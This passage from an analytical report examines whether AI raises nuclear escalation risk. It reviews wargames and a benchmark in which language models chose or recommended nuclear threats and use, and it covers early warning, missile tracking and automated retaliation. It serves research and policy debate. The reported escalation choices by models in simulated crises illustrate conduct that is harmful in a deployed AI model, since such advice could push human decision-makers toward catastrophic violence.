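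The deadline games also had more frightening briefings. One said that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", and another said that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. No scenario appeared both with and without a deadline, so Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

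*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the accident rule. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and every one escalated the crisis because the rule could not make an action milder. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The table counts both under GPT-5.2, although it had chosen a less extreme option each time. Payne discloses this, but the headline figures still include it.

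Nuclear use was also less frequent than the figure of 20 games out of 21 suggests. An average game contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching the tactical level, 96 per cent of games would contain at least one that did. According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model took actions at or above that level at most 11 per cent of the time. The count also includes threats against cities, which rank above tactical use on Payne's ladder but do not involve firing a weapon.

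The games are still useful for comparing models because all three played both sides under the same rules. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 stayed passive while Claude won by escalating. But each pair met only six times, so the exact percentages could easily change if Payne ran the tournament again.

### A benchmark of 151 scenarios

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Seventy-six are about escalation, and there are 25 each on arms control, non-proliferation (stopping another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (deciding whether to seek nuclear weapons). The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that works on military decision software for the US government.

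The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying which country made the decision and adding sentences to the text. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. A model that picked at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time and nuclear use 20 per cent.

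A single escalation score can mislead. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

A model's restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 per cent of the time, whereas ERNIE and GPT-5.2 mostly cooperated. On proliferation, at least 99 per cent of each model's answers advised against seeking nuclear weapons. On non-proliferation, the models mostly favoured a moderate level of intervention.

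The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to an escalation prompt were the same only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model picks a nuclear option one time in five, an officer who asks it the same question five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once, and can then show the commander whichever answer they prefer.

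### Scenario, wording and menu

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's deadline games, but in the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Payne's games gave it many turns, an opponent that was also escalating and a reward for the higher move, while the benchmark asked a single question about somebody else's crisis. Some combination of these differences probably explains the gap, but neither study can show which matters most.

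Within the benchmark, the country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect differences in states' nuclear doctrines, which often came up in a sample of the models' explanations, rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The rates for the other five models did not change significantly.

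An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found the opposite pattern across countries. Elbaum and Panter report that the models it tested were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Both results can be right, since the benchmark used older models and its scenarios were not specifically nuclear, but together they make it hard to say that models favour any particular side.

Rewording a prompt can change a language model's advice even when the meaning stays the same. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models write their own recommendations to the president in a crisis over Taiwan, rather than choose from a fixed list. They collected 20 answers at a time and used a program to measure how much the meanings differed. Every model gave substantially different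 advice from one answer to the next. For most of the models, rewording the prompt could make more difference than the randomness in how they choose words. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, as Elbaum and Panter suggest, would therefore make a tool look more consistent than it is, because two officers who phrase the same question differently might still get different plans.

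A fixed menu of answers can also force a model to give one it would not otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and asking for an alternative. Models chose "None of the above" in 19 per cent of answers on escalation and 39 per cent of the others. On arms control, they chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

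Twenty-eight of the 40 alternatives were close to what the same model had usually chosen from the menu. Of the other 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. The menu may therefore make models look slightly more forceful than they are, though the sample is too small to be sure.

### The missing human players

Of these six studies, only Lamparth and colleagues' experiment compared models with people, and it offered no nuclear options. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the taboo that has kept governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945. But real leaders were not playing for territory points, so to find out whether the models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, Payne would need people to play the same game under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues also lack a human baseline, and they explain that experts disagree so much on these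 questions that a fair baseline would need a wide range of people.

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, make a more basic objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between models provide data about models and little evidence of how a nuclear crisis between governments would unfold. This is a strong objection to using the games as forecasts, but it matters less for decision support, where buyers need to know how the model itself behaves.

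Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of what is in their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts rarely appear in the training data, and little has been written about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Rivera and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2024. It is plausible but untested, though researchers could test it by training a model further on material about de-escalation and then repeating the games.

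### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played a president or a premier rather than advising one, and the briefing described the premier as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. When Gemini wrote that its "intuitive and dramatic style" was a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own habits in either role. That is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between models, but it does not show how forceful any of them would have been without a character to play.

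A military staff might well ask a model to play the enemy, to see how a rival could respond to a plan. Payne's games come close to that use, though an officer who wants advice would not normally ask a model to pretend to be a premier. Lamparth's simulated pacifists and sociopaths behaved alike, which is discouraging because a model that plays every opponent the same way could give a staff false confidence about how a particular government will react. However, the models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may be better at playing different opponents.

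The benchmark is closer to advice, since its questions are about what a state should do. It is still very different from use in a headquarters, where staff would add intelligence reports, ask follow-up questions and argue with the answer. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation, and describes research that instead uses a detailed crisis over Taiwan in 2030.

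A direct test would give one model the same crisis twice, once as the leader and once as an adviser, and then have officers decide with and without its advice. None of the six studies did this. A model's tendency towards escalation or restraint would have limited effect if officers rejected its advice or asked again until it agreed with them.

### Models released since

The newest models in these six studies are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all in the benchmark. None of the studies covers Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released by June 2026, two months before the benchmark appeared. Nor do any of them cover Grok, which the Pentagon offers on GenAI.mil.

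It is uncertain how well results carry over from one model version to the next. Payne sees strong similarities with an earlier experiment, in which previous models from the same three companies played repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. Gemini played ruthlessly then too, and OpenAI's models cooperated even when they did much worse as a result. But in Rivera's simulation, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and its GPT-4 among the least.

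King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* points out that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough, since GPT-5.2 looked cautious until it had a deadline. Jensen and colleagues add that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain version they tested. An armed force would therefore have to test the system its staff actually use repeatedly in several kinds of crisis, and retest it whenever the supplier replaces the model.

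## Does AI raise or lower the risk of escalation?

A language model that always advised restraint, unlike those in most of the simulations, could still be part of a system that makes war more likely. If the system became very good at finding a rival's missiles, the rival might fire them before losing them. Besides giving advice, AI can change how long leaders have to think, what they can detect, how well they understand a rival and which decisions they leave to machines. Any of these changes could raise or lower the risk of escalation, and people who disagree about the outcome often base their arguments on the same feature of the technology.

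### Time to think

Critics worry that faster analysis will leave less time for deliberation. *Computer says, "war"?*, by Erskine and Miller (2026), introduces a collection of research on how AI could influence decisions to go to war. They argue that faster decision cycles reduce human oversight and give the software's calculations more weight. Dominika Kunertova, who wrote the Atlantic Council study of algorithmic warfare, adds that leaders under time pressure may rely more on outputs that an enemy has corrupted.

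But faster software could also leave people more time for their own work. Vold, a contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, suggests that AI could narrow down commanders' options, help them picture the situation and compensate for fatigue. Narrowing the options risks what Talbert calls the triage trap, but few people would object to help with fatigue.

A hypothetical example shows how both sides of this debate could be right. Suppose a rival needs six hours to prepare an attack and a government needs three hours to work out what is happening, which leaves the government three hours to decide what to do and call the rival. If software cuts the government's analysis to half an hour, it has five and a half hours. But if new software also lets the rival prepare its attack in one hour, the government has only half an hour. Both countries are then six times faster, and the government has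 a sixth of the time it originally had to deliberate.

A government has more time to decide when its own tools speed up analysis, and less when its rival's tools speed up planning. The US Army and Air Force have mostly promoted faster planning, which ought to worry a rival. The defender's software cannot shorten a missile's flight time, so faster analysis of a missile warning would give leaders more time to think, unless somebody changed the procedure to make them decide sooner.

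Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the superpowers kept their proxy wars limited partly because leaders had hours to decide and could talk directly. They expect AI to strain both safeguards, though they accept that new crisis-management technology could partly offset the strain.

Doubts about AI can also slow leaders down. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, summarises Michael Horowitz's argument that the speed of autonomous weapons could tempt a state to strike first, but that uncertainty about whether they work, and about how the enemy's weapons would react, could make it hesitate. Planning software may cause similar hesitation, since nobody has been able to test it in a war between nuclear powers.

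### One alarm, then another

Extra minutes matter most when a warning system reports a nuclear attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a system checks for an attack once a day and that the chance of one on any given day is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days, or about once every three years. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

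(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 per cent.

About ten alarms in eleven are false, because quiet days are far more common than attacks. If a second system with the same detection and false-alarm rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 to 99 per cent. But if the second system has only reanalysed the same satellite feed and repeats the first system's result, the chance stays at 9 per cent.

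| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% |
| Two alarms from the same data | 9% |
| Two alarms, where the second system repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms | 49% |
| Two independent alarms | 99% |
| One alarm, when leaders already put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 | 91% |
| One alarm from a system with a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for two systems that share some sensors or software. Even a small overlap removes much of the reassurance that a second alarm seems to offer. A decision-support tool that merges many feeds into one picture can hide the overlap, just as the standard format of the report on the Chinese ship hid the chatbot behind it. A tool that recorded where each alarm came from would help leaders notice the overlap.

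In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) hope that AI will make early warning more reliable. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, but a false alarm could then start a war. In 1983 Soviet satellites falsely reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

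As the last row of the table shows, cutting false alarms to a tenth also makes each alarm more convincing. Leaders who would wait when an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real might not wait at 50 per cent, so each remaining false alarm could be more dangerous. The overall risk still falls if the better system makes leaders less than ten times as likely to act on any given false alarm.

Leaders cannot do this calculation with real figures because nobody knows the chance of an attack on a given day, and no missile-warning system has ever had a nuclear attack to detect. This matters because the same signal looks far more convincing in a crisis, as the fifth row shows. The same is true of an unexplained drop in a tool's accuracy.

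### Finding the missiles

Many nuclear powers keep missiles on lorries or in submarines so that a rival cannot find and destroy them first. AI could make them easier to find by combining satellite pictures, radar and other intelligence. Geist and Lohn's study for the research institute RAND draws on three workshops held in 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear security. At one of them, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes, disagreed, arguing that the rival could learn to deceive the software.

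Even a perfectly detected mobile launcher can move before a weapon arrives. A launcher travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 13 square kilometres after two minutes, and within about 314 after ten. In RAND's model, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine-launched missile with a flight time of ten minutes. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and at very close range even conventional weapons might work.

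An attacker would therefore need weapons close to the launchers as well as good software. The arrival of those weapons would alarm the defender, which might feel forced to fire its missiles before they were destroyed. The attacker would be under pressure too, because its chance to strike might last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away, and could verify this more easily than they could inspect each other's algorithms.

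A system for tracking nuclear launchers can unsettle a rival just by appearing to work, and one that nearly works might even be more dangerous than one that works fully. Suppose an attacker could destroy 95 of a defender's 100 launchers. The attacker would still have five nuclear missiles to fear, which is a strong reason not to strike. But the defender may conclude from the same figures that it will lose almost everything if it waits.

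Such fears appear to affect policy. Geist and Lohn link Russia's new investment in large missiles in fixed silos to worries about its mobile ones. Silos are easy to find, so Russia would probably have to launch these missiles during an attack instead of waiting until it was over, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. Russia also has other motives, such as concern about American missile defences, so it is hard to say how much of the investment is due to AI.

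According to Geist and Lohn, China's defence planners are seriously alarmed that AI could expose the country's mobile launchers, which it relies on heavily for deterrence. The United States wants to be able to track the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, and China fears that the same technology could eventually threaten its own. This is an American account from 2018, so it is better evidence that the worry exists than of how strongly Chinese leaders hold it now.

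Better detection could also reassure both sides. If neither could prepare an attack in secret, each would have less reason to fear one. The United States might then need fewer weapons to reassure its allies, and a smaller arsenal would look less threatening to its rivals. Geist and Lohn think this would take unusually favourable conditions, with both sides having equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions and justified confidence in their systems. Equal intelligence is hard to arrange because a government with better surveillance has little reason to share what it learns. A satellite picture of a launcher in its garage can also reassure one side that no attack is coming while showing the other that it cannot hide its launcher.

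James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks that countermeasures would defeat attempts to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces even if the attacker had AI far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report this view but reply that unjustified fears could still make states quick to strike. Erskine and Miller similarly expect AI to create more uncertainty about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack than real ability to disarm an enemy.

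The tools can give both sides a reason to strike first. Grauer summarises Jacquelyn Schneider's argument that if a force depends on a central information system that an enemy could disable, the enemy gains by attacking the system before the force can use it, and the force gains by using it before losing it. A more dispersed network would weaken both incentives.

### Reading the other side

Erskine and Miller argue that AI could make it harder for governments in a crisis to work out each other's intentions, because each assumes that it is dealing with people who deliberate, feel fear and understand signals. In one scenario from their collection, an autonomous underwater vehicle does not recognise a shot as a warning, and this helps to start a war. A person using decision-support software would probably still hear about the shot, but if the software's summary left it out, the effect could be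 much the same.

AI may also make it harder to judge who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. One may not know that the other's hackers are already inside its systems. Both could then enter a war believing they have good reason to expect victory. The article is mainly about AI more capable than people, but this argument also applies to less advanced AI.

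Better information could correct some of these mistakes. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* suggests using satellite images and radar to check the nuclear threats that Russia has made since invading Ukraine in 2022. A threat is less alarming if, for example, the images show nothing unusual at the bases where the warheads are kept. AI could help by comparing new images with thousands of old ones.

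A government can't infer what a rival will do just from knowing where its forces are, and having that information can make the government overconfident. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), a case study of the war in Ukraine, argues that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident. Geist and Lohn warn that an aggressor who thinks it can predict escalation may take risks it would have avoided if it were uncertain. A tool that is usually right about a rival could encourage such risks more than one whose predictions are plainly unreliable.

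Kenneth Payne, who later ran the 21 simulated nuclear crises, argued in a 2018 article cited by Rendall and colleagues that software designed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. He thought the crisis required empathy and an understanding of context, which he doubted AI would have had. This is a fair criticism of software with a fixed model of the enemy, but it is less clear how far it applies to language models, which learn from a great deal of writing about how people behave under pressure.

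Writers also disagree about how much a rival should know about these systems. Geist and Lohn consider the radical idea of giving the adversary the algorithm that advises one's own leaders on escalation. The adversary could then see which actions would provoke a response, so it would be less likely to provoke one by mistake. But it could also take hostile actions that fall just short of provoking a response, or look for ways to fool the software. Kunertova recommends almost the opposite, that NATO keep the workings of its sensitive systems obscure so that an attacker cannot estimate how much it stands to lose by interfering with them.

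Openness helps most when the greater danger is that a cautious rival might misread a signal, while secrecy is more useful when the greater danger is a rival deliberately looking for a weakness. A government could publish the limits it sets on a tool without publishing the tool itself, which would give a cautious rival some of the benefit of openness.

### Leaving the decision to a machine

A threat is more believable if the person who makes it cannot back down. If a machine controls retaliation, an attacker cannot hope to escape it by killing the other side's leaders or frightening them into inaction. Erskine and Miller accept that automating retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence in this way, though they strongly oppose doing so. Towards the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a system called the Dead Hand, which would have launched the surviving missiles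 automatically if it could not contact the political leadership after an attack. The Soviets seem to have chosen Perimetr instead, a version that would pass authority to commanders in the field and always require a human decision.

A system that retaliates automatically cannot back down when it is wrong. With the figures in the warning example, a system that retaliated after a single alarm would be responding to a false one about ten times in eleven. Geist and Lohn explain that the threat of automatic retaliation deters an attack out of the blue well but is disastrous in a crisis, when both sides move their forces to send signals. The threat also deters only rivals who know about it and believe it, so a secret system takes away its owner's choice without deterring anyone.

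Governments have largely rejected full automation of nuclear decisions. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for these decisions, President Biden and President Xi agreed on human control in November 2024, and 61 states supported a similar principle at a summit in Seoul that year. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, because automation might appeal to a weaker state whose position is worsening.

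Erskine and Miller worry that, even with a human in control, a president might formally make the decision but in practice endorse an AI output that nobody in the room can check. They also ask whether there would be a single decision-making loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which do not always cooperate well. Several might build their own tools and send the president competing assessments.

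Erskine and Miller see these competing assessments as an added difficulty for leaders. Disagreement between the tools would be inconvenient, but if they use different data, it is also a useful reason to wait. A single recommendation would hide that disagreement.

### How much does technology matter?

All these arguments assume that technology has an important influence on escalation. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge questions this, concluding from three Cold War cases that technology rarely causes escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. She calls technology "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition" for escalation, which she attributes mainly to political and strategic choices.

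South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* describes how NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy of massive nuclear retaliation, in 1954, when the technology for it was still rudimentary. By the time NATO had better means of carrying out the threat, its policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If technology had been driving policy, one would expect them to have become less cautious as those means improved.

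The article extends the argument to India and Pakistan. When Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil area of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, it used an old plan for an old political aim. But the author doubts that the Cold War is a complete guide to South Asia. India and Pakistan often clash along their shared border, so even a small technical advance by one could make the other fear a first strike.

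Talmadge's evidence is stronger for deliberate escalation than for the other kinds. According to South Asian Voices, she gives technology a larger role in inadvertent escalation, especially when leaders think moving first gives them an advantage. No Cold War crisis ended in nuclear war, so her cases cannot show what would have caused one. If technology is sometimes necessary for escalation, keeping it out of a crisis could sometimes prevent escalation, even if the motive is political.

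Decision-support software also differs from Cold War technologies because it can help leaders decide whether to act. A more accurate missile may tempt a leader to act, but it provides no advice. If software helps to assess the threat, draft the options and predict the enemy's reply, it becomes part of the political choice that Talmadge treats as the main cause of escalation.

Erskine and Miller consider a role for AI in decisions about starting a war "imminent and inevitable", partly because states want to match their rivals. Contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested a tool for predicting attacks by the Taliban. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that the step from such a tool to decisions about starting a war is still speculative. The step is fairly short, though, because a prediction that an enemy is about to attack is already an argument for attacking first.

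James Johnson, a political scientist who writes on AI and nuclear weapons, puts more weight on new dangers. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) uses Cold War ideas about inadvertent escalation to ask whether AI increases the risk. In his later book *AI and the Bomb*, he warns that AI trained on human data will carry "the biases of states and designers" into weapon systems (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). But Johnson is not simply a pessimist, since Rendall and colleagues also cite the book among works suggesting that AI might reduce misperception.

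Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technologies, go further and argue that these technologies are affecting stability so much that the assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer hold. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), an article from the same roundtable, gives some reason for caution about such claims. The US Navy, for example, spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun that officials and companies had called revolutionary, then cancelled it in 2021.

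The article concludes that people tend to overestimate a new technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. But its examples are physical weapons, and AI is already more a part of daily life than guns ever were. In 2018 Geist and Lohn thought it plausible that AI could advise on at least some aspects of escalation by 2040. A staff officer can already get such advice from a language model, whatever its quality.

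### A drone attack in the Baltic

The Atlantic Council study, published on 30 March 2026, examined more directly whether AI changes the point at which a conflict escalates. The think tank carried it out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova reviewed published documents and interviewed experts, then tested the resulting ideas at a private workshop in Washington and developed a set of future scenarios.

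The experts thought an adversary would most likely attack military AI by blinding sensors, spreading misinformation, cutting undersea cables or spying on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of the system, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power the least. People fall for personalised phishing, have biases and lose skills they no longer practise.

The workshop then considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. Participants discussed seven possible responses:

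| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming | First choices, often used together |
| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and laser or microwave weapons | Second line of response |
| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, but not an immediate response |
| A nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Least likely and most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

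Kunertova presents this as a ranking of responses by how escalatory they seemed, but also describes diplomacy and electronic warfare as the "most preferred" responses. Participants could prefer a response for reasons other than how escalatory it seemed. For example, they did not count sanctions among the immediate responses because sanctions work slowly, a reason that has little to do with how dangerous sanctions are.

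The study's main finding is that when a conflict escalates depends on the effects on the ground, meaning the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, rather than on the use of AI itself. Participants considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. However, according to the study, AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, even if the threshold for escalation stays the same.

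The workshop supports the main finding only modestly. Kunertova does not say how many people took part or report asking anyone to judge the same attack with ordinary drones. Without that comparison, the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of a lethal attack on NATO members. Experts meeting in Washington also cannot show how a Russian leader would react to an AI-enabled attack by NATO.

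The participants' objections to the nuclear option show that effects are not all that matters. They worried about proportionality, but also about breaking the nuclear taboo, setting a precedent and encouraging other states to acquire nuclear weapons. The last three concerns would apply even if the explosion killed nobody. *Evaluating Escalation* (Lin-Greenberg, 2023) therefore proposes a framework for describing escalation by the means that states use.

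An earlier study by the same author, *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), fits the workshop's finding better. It argues that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft do not. When a drone is shot down, no pilot dies. A drone is a different means from a crewed aircraft, but the difference matters at least partly because of its effect, so the two approaches overlap more than their names suggest.

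Kunertova's scenarios vary two things, which are whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their rivals feel more threatened:

| | Rivals do not feel more threatened | Rivals feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real advantage | "Guarded opportunism": the most plausible | "Brave new world": less likely, but the most dangerous |
| AI gives no decisive advantage | "AI fatigue": the least likely | "Minority report": hype causes an arms race |

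In the "guarded opportunism" scenario, sabotage and disinformation increase, but existing rules still limit escalation. In "brave new world", shorter decision times and autonomous weapons lead to spirals of escalation, and some states come to treat a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as a form of electronic warfare. In "minority report", the software does not work especially well, but leaders believe it does and wrongly conclude that routine exercises are cover for an attack. This resembles Geist and Lohn's worry about perceived capabilities.

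Besides advising NATO to keep sensitive systems obscure, the study makes two recommendations closely related to escalation. One is to teach commanders and politicians how AI works, so that they don't overreact to it. The other is for allies to agree in advance on what would trigger a response, and to give commanders authority to act when time is short. That might prevent paralysis, but it would also give political leaders less chance to stop a response to a false alarm.

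### Evidence and assumptions

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Armed forces could measure how long their staffs spend debating a decision with and without the software. They could test how often their sensors find their own mobile launchers in exercises, and how often two warning systems fail together. The Atlantic Council could run its Baltic scenario again with ordinary drones. Governments would keep many of the results secret, so their rivals would still have to guess at them and might well assume the worst.

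Other disagreements rest on assumptions that no test can settle in advance. Talmadge's conclusions apply to AI only if it resembles earlier military technologies in relevant ways, and Trinkunas and Lin assume that much has changed. Those who hope that better detection will reassure both sides assume that neither wants a war. If one does, the same sensors will help it choose when to attack. Advocates of automatic retaliation assume that a rival will weigh the threat calmly, although the threat is meant to deter people during a crisis.

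Some writers also define stability in different ways. In a journal issue that Grauer reviewed, some contributors counted only the incentives to build more arms or start a war, while others also counted the incentives to escalate a war already under way. A tool that made a surprise attack less tempting but an existing war harder to contain would be stabilising by the narrower definition and possibly destabilising by the wider one, even if everyone agreed on its effects.

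They may also have different periods in mind. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops agreed that the riskiest time is just after AI gains a new capability, before people understand its limits. Later, the software might make fewer errors than the people it replaces. In the issue that Grauer reviewed, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of cyber weapons, in which growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Someone who expects AI to make the next few crises more dangerous could therefore agree with someone who expects it to make crises safer by 2040.

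## Is it safer to go without the tools, or to guard them?

An army could avoid every software failure described so far by not using the software. It would then depend on the kind of staff work that led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and its opponents might still use such software. Supporters of the tools argue that this army would be more vulnerable because it would find enemy launchers later, move ammunition more slowly, and need much larger headquarters, which are easier to find and bomb.

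The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) warns that if a force expects too much of a new technology, it may become overconfident, and if it expects too little, it may give a decisive advantage to an opponent that adapts faster. Which risk is greater depends on how much the tools really help.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that deploys at short notice. It developed its version of Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, reports that a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated American targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

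The figure measures how many people it takes to reach a given level of performance, not how many targets were correct or what hitting them achieved. Probasco's team watched one development exercise and interviewed people who had built or used the system, but left out operational details because the system was in use. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the two teams were compared. The 2003 cell was also fighting a real enemy, while the corps was practising on simulations and test ranges.

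AI was probably responsible for only part of the saving. Maven also gave the corps direct access to satellite images and replaced a manual process for requesting and approving strikes, which ordinary software could also have improved. But the difference was a hundredfold, so a substantial gain would remain even after generous allowances for these other changes.

The corps also cut the time it takes to pass on a target to under a minute, according to C4ISRNET, a defence news site. Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a team of 20 split that work equally, with one person on each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

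In the Iran war, the campaign reached 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that AI tools could cut processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. *Beyond Targeting*, CSET's July 2026 report (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), cites his statement and press accounts as signs that Maven made the high tempo possible. That is likely, but we can't know how many targets planners would have reached without Maven.

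No one has shown that faster targeting produced a better strategic result. The Strait of Hormuz stayed closed while the number of targets rose, although the war might have gone worse for the United States if targeting had been slower. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of the tools, write that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless commanders also change who decides, who validates and who oversees.

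Fewer misidentified targets would be more valuable than speed. In theory, software can compare a proposed target with newer images and help staff keep track of nearby civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research on how AI could reduce civilian harm, but they think it could also increase harm, depending on how well leaders implement and oversee it. A tool that lowered the error rate could still lead to more wrong strikes in total if it also led a force to hit many more targets.

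Some of the most promising uses do not involve choosing targets. The American process for planning air missions takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to take-off. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could speed up steps that take 60 of those hours. Matching aircraft, crews and weapons to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours and might take only a few. Delivery companies already solve similar scheduling problems.

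These are projections for software that does not yet exist, and the main obstacle is data. A program cannot assign a pilot to fire a missile without knowing whether the pilot is qualified to use it, and that information may be kept in a squadron's own spreadsheet. But schedules are easier to check than guesses about an enemy's intentions, so a military that rejected all decision-support tools would lose some of their safest uses along with the dangerous ones.

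### The cost of waiting

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues against delay. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment, whereas Russian engineers can change a weapon within weeks of learning how it performed in battle. The paper's main example is the Lancet, a small Russian drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024.

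This is good evidence that cheap weapons improve quickly when their makers learn from combat. It is weaker evidence about decision support, since a Lancet is a weapon and its success depends heavily on its price. The hit rate of 77.7 per cent is also Russia's own claim. Ruzic wants American buyers to judge weapons by cost per effect, which is more informative than a laboratory score but still a proxy for progress in a war.

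Ruzic adds that Chinese planners see Western caution as an opportunity. In the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, Wang Ronghui has described "dissipative warfare", which aims to throw an opponent's military, political and economic systems into disorder. On Ruzic's reading, delays from human review, certification and audits create the opening for this. Yet China's armed forces also train to exploit haste, as they did with decoys at Zhurihe.

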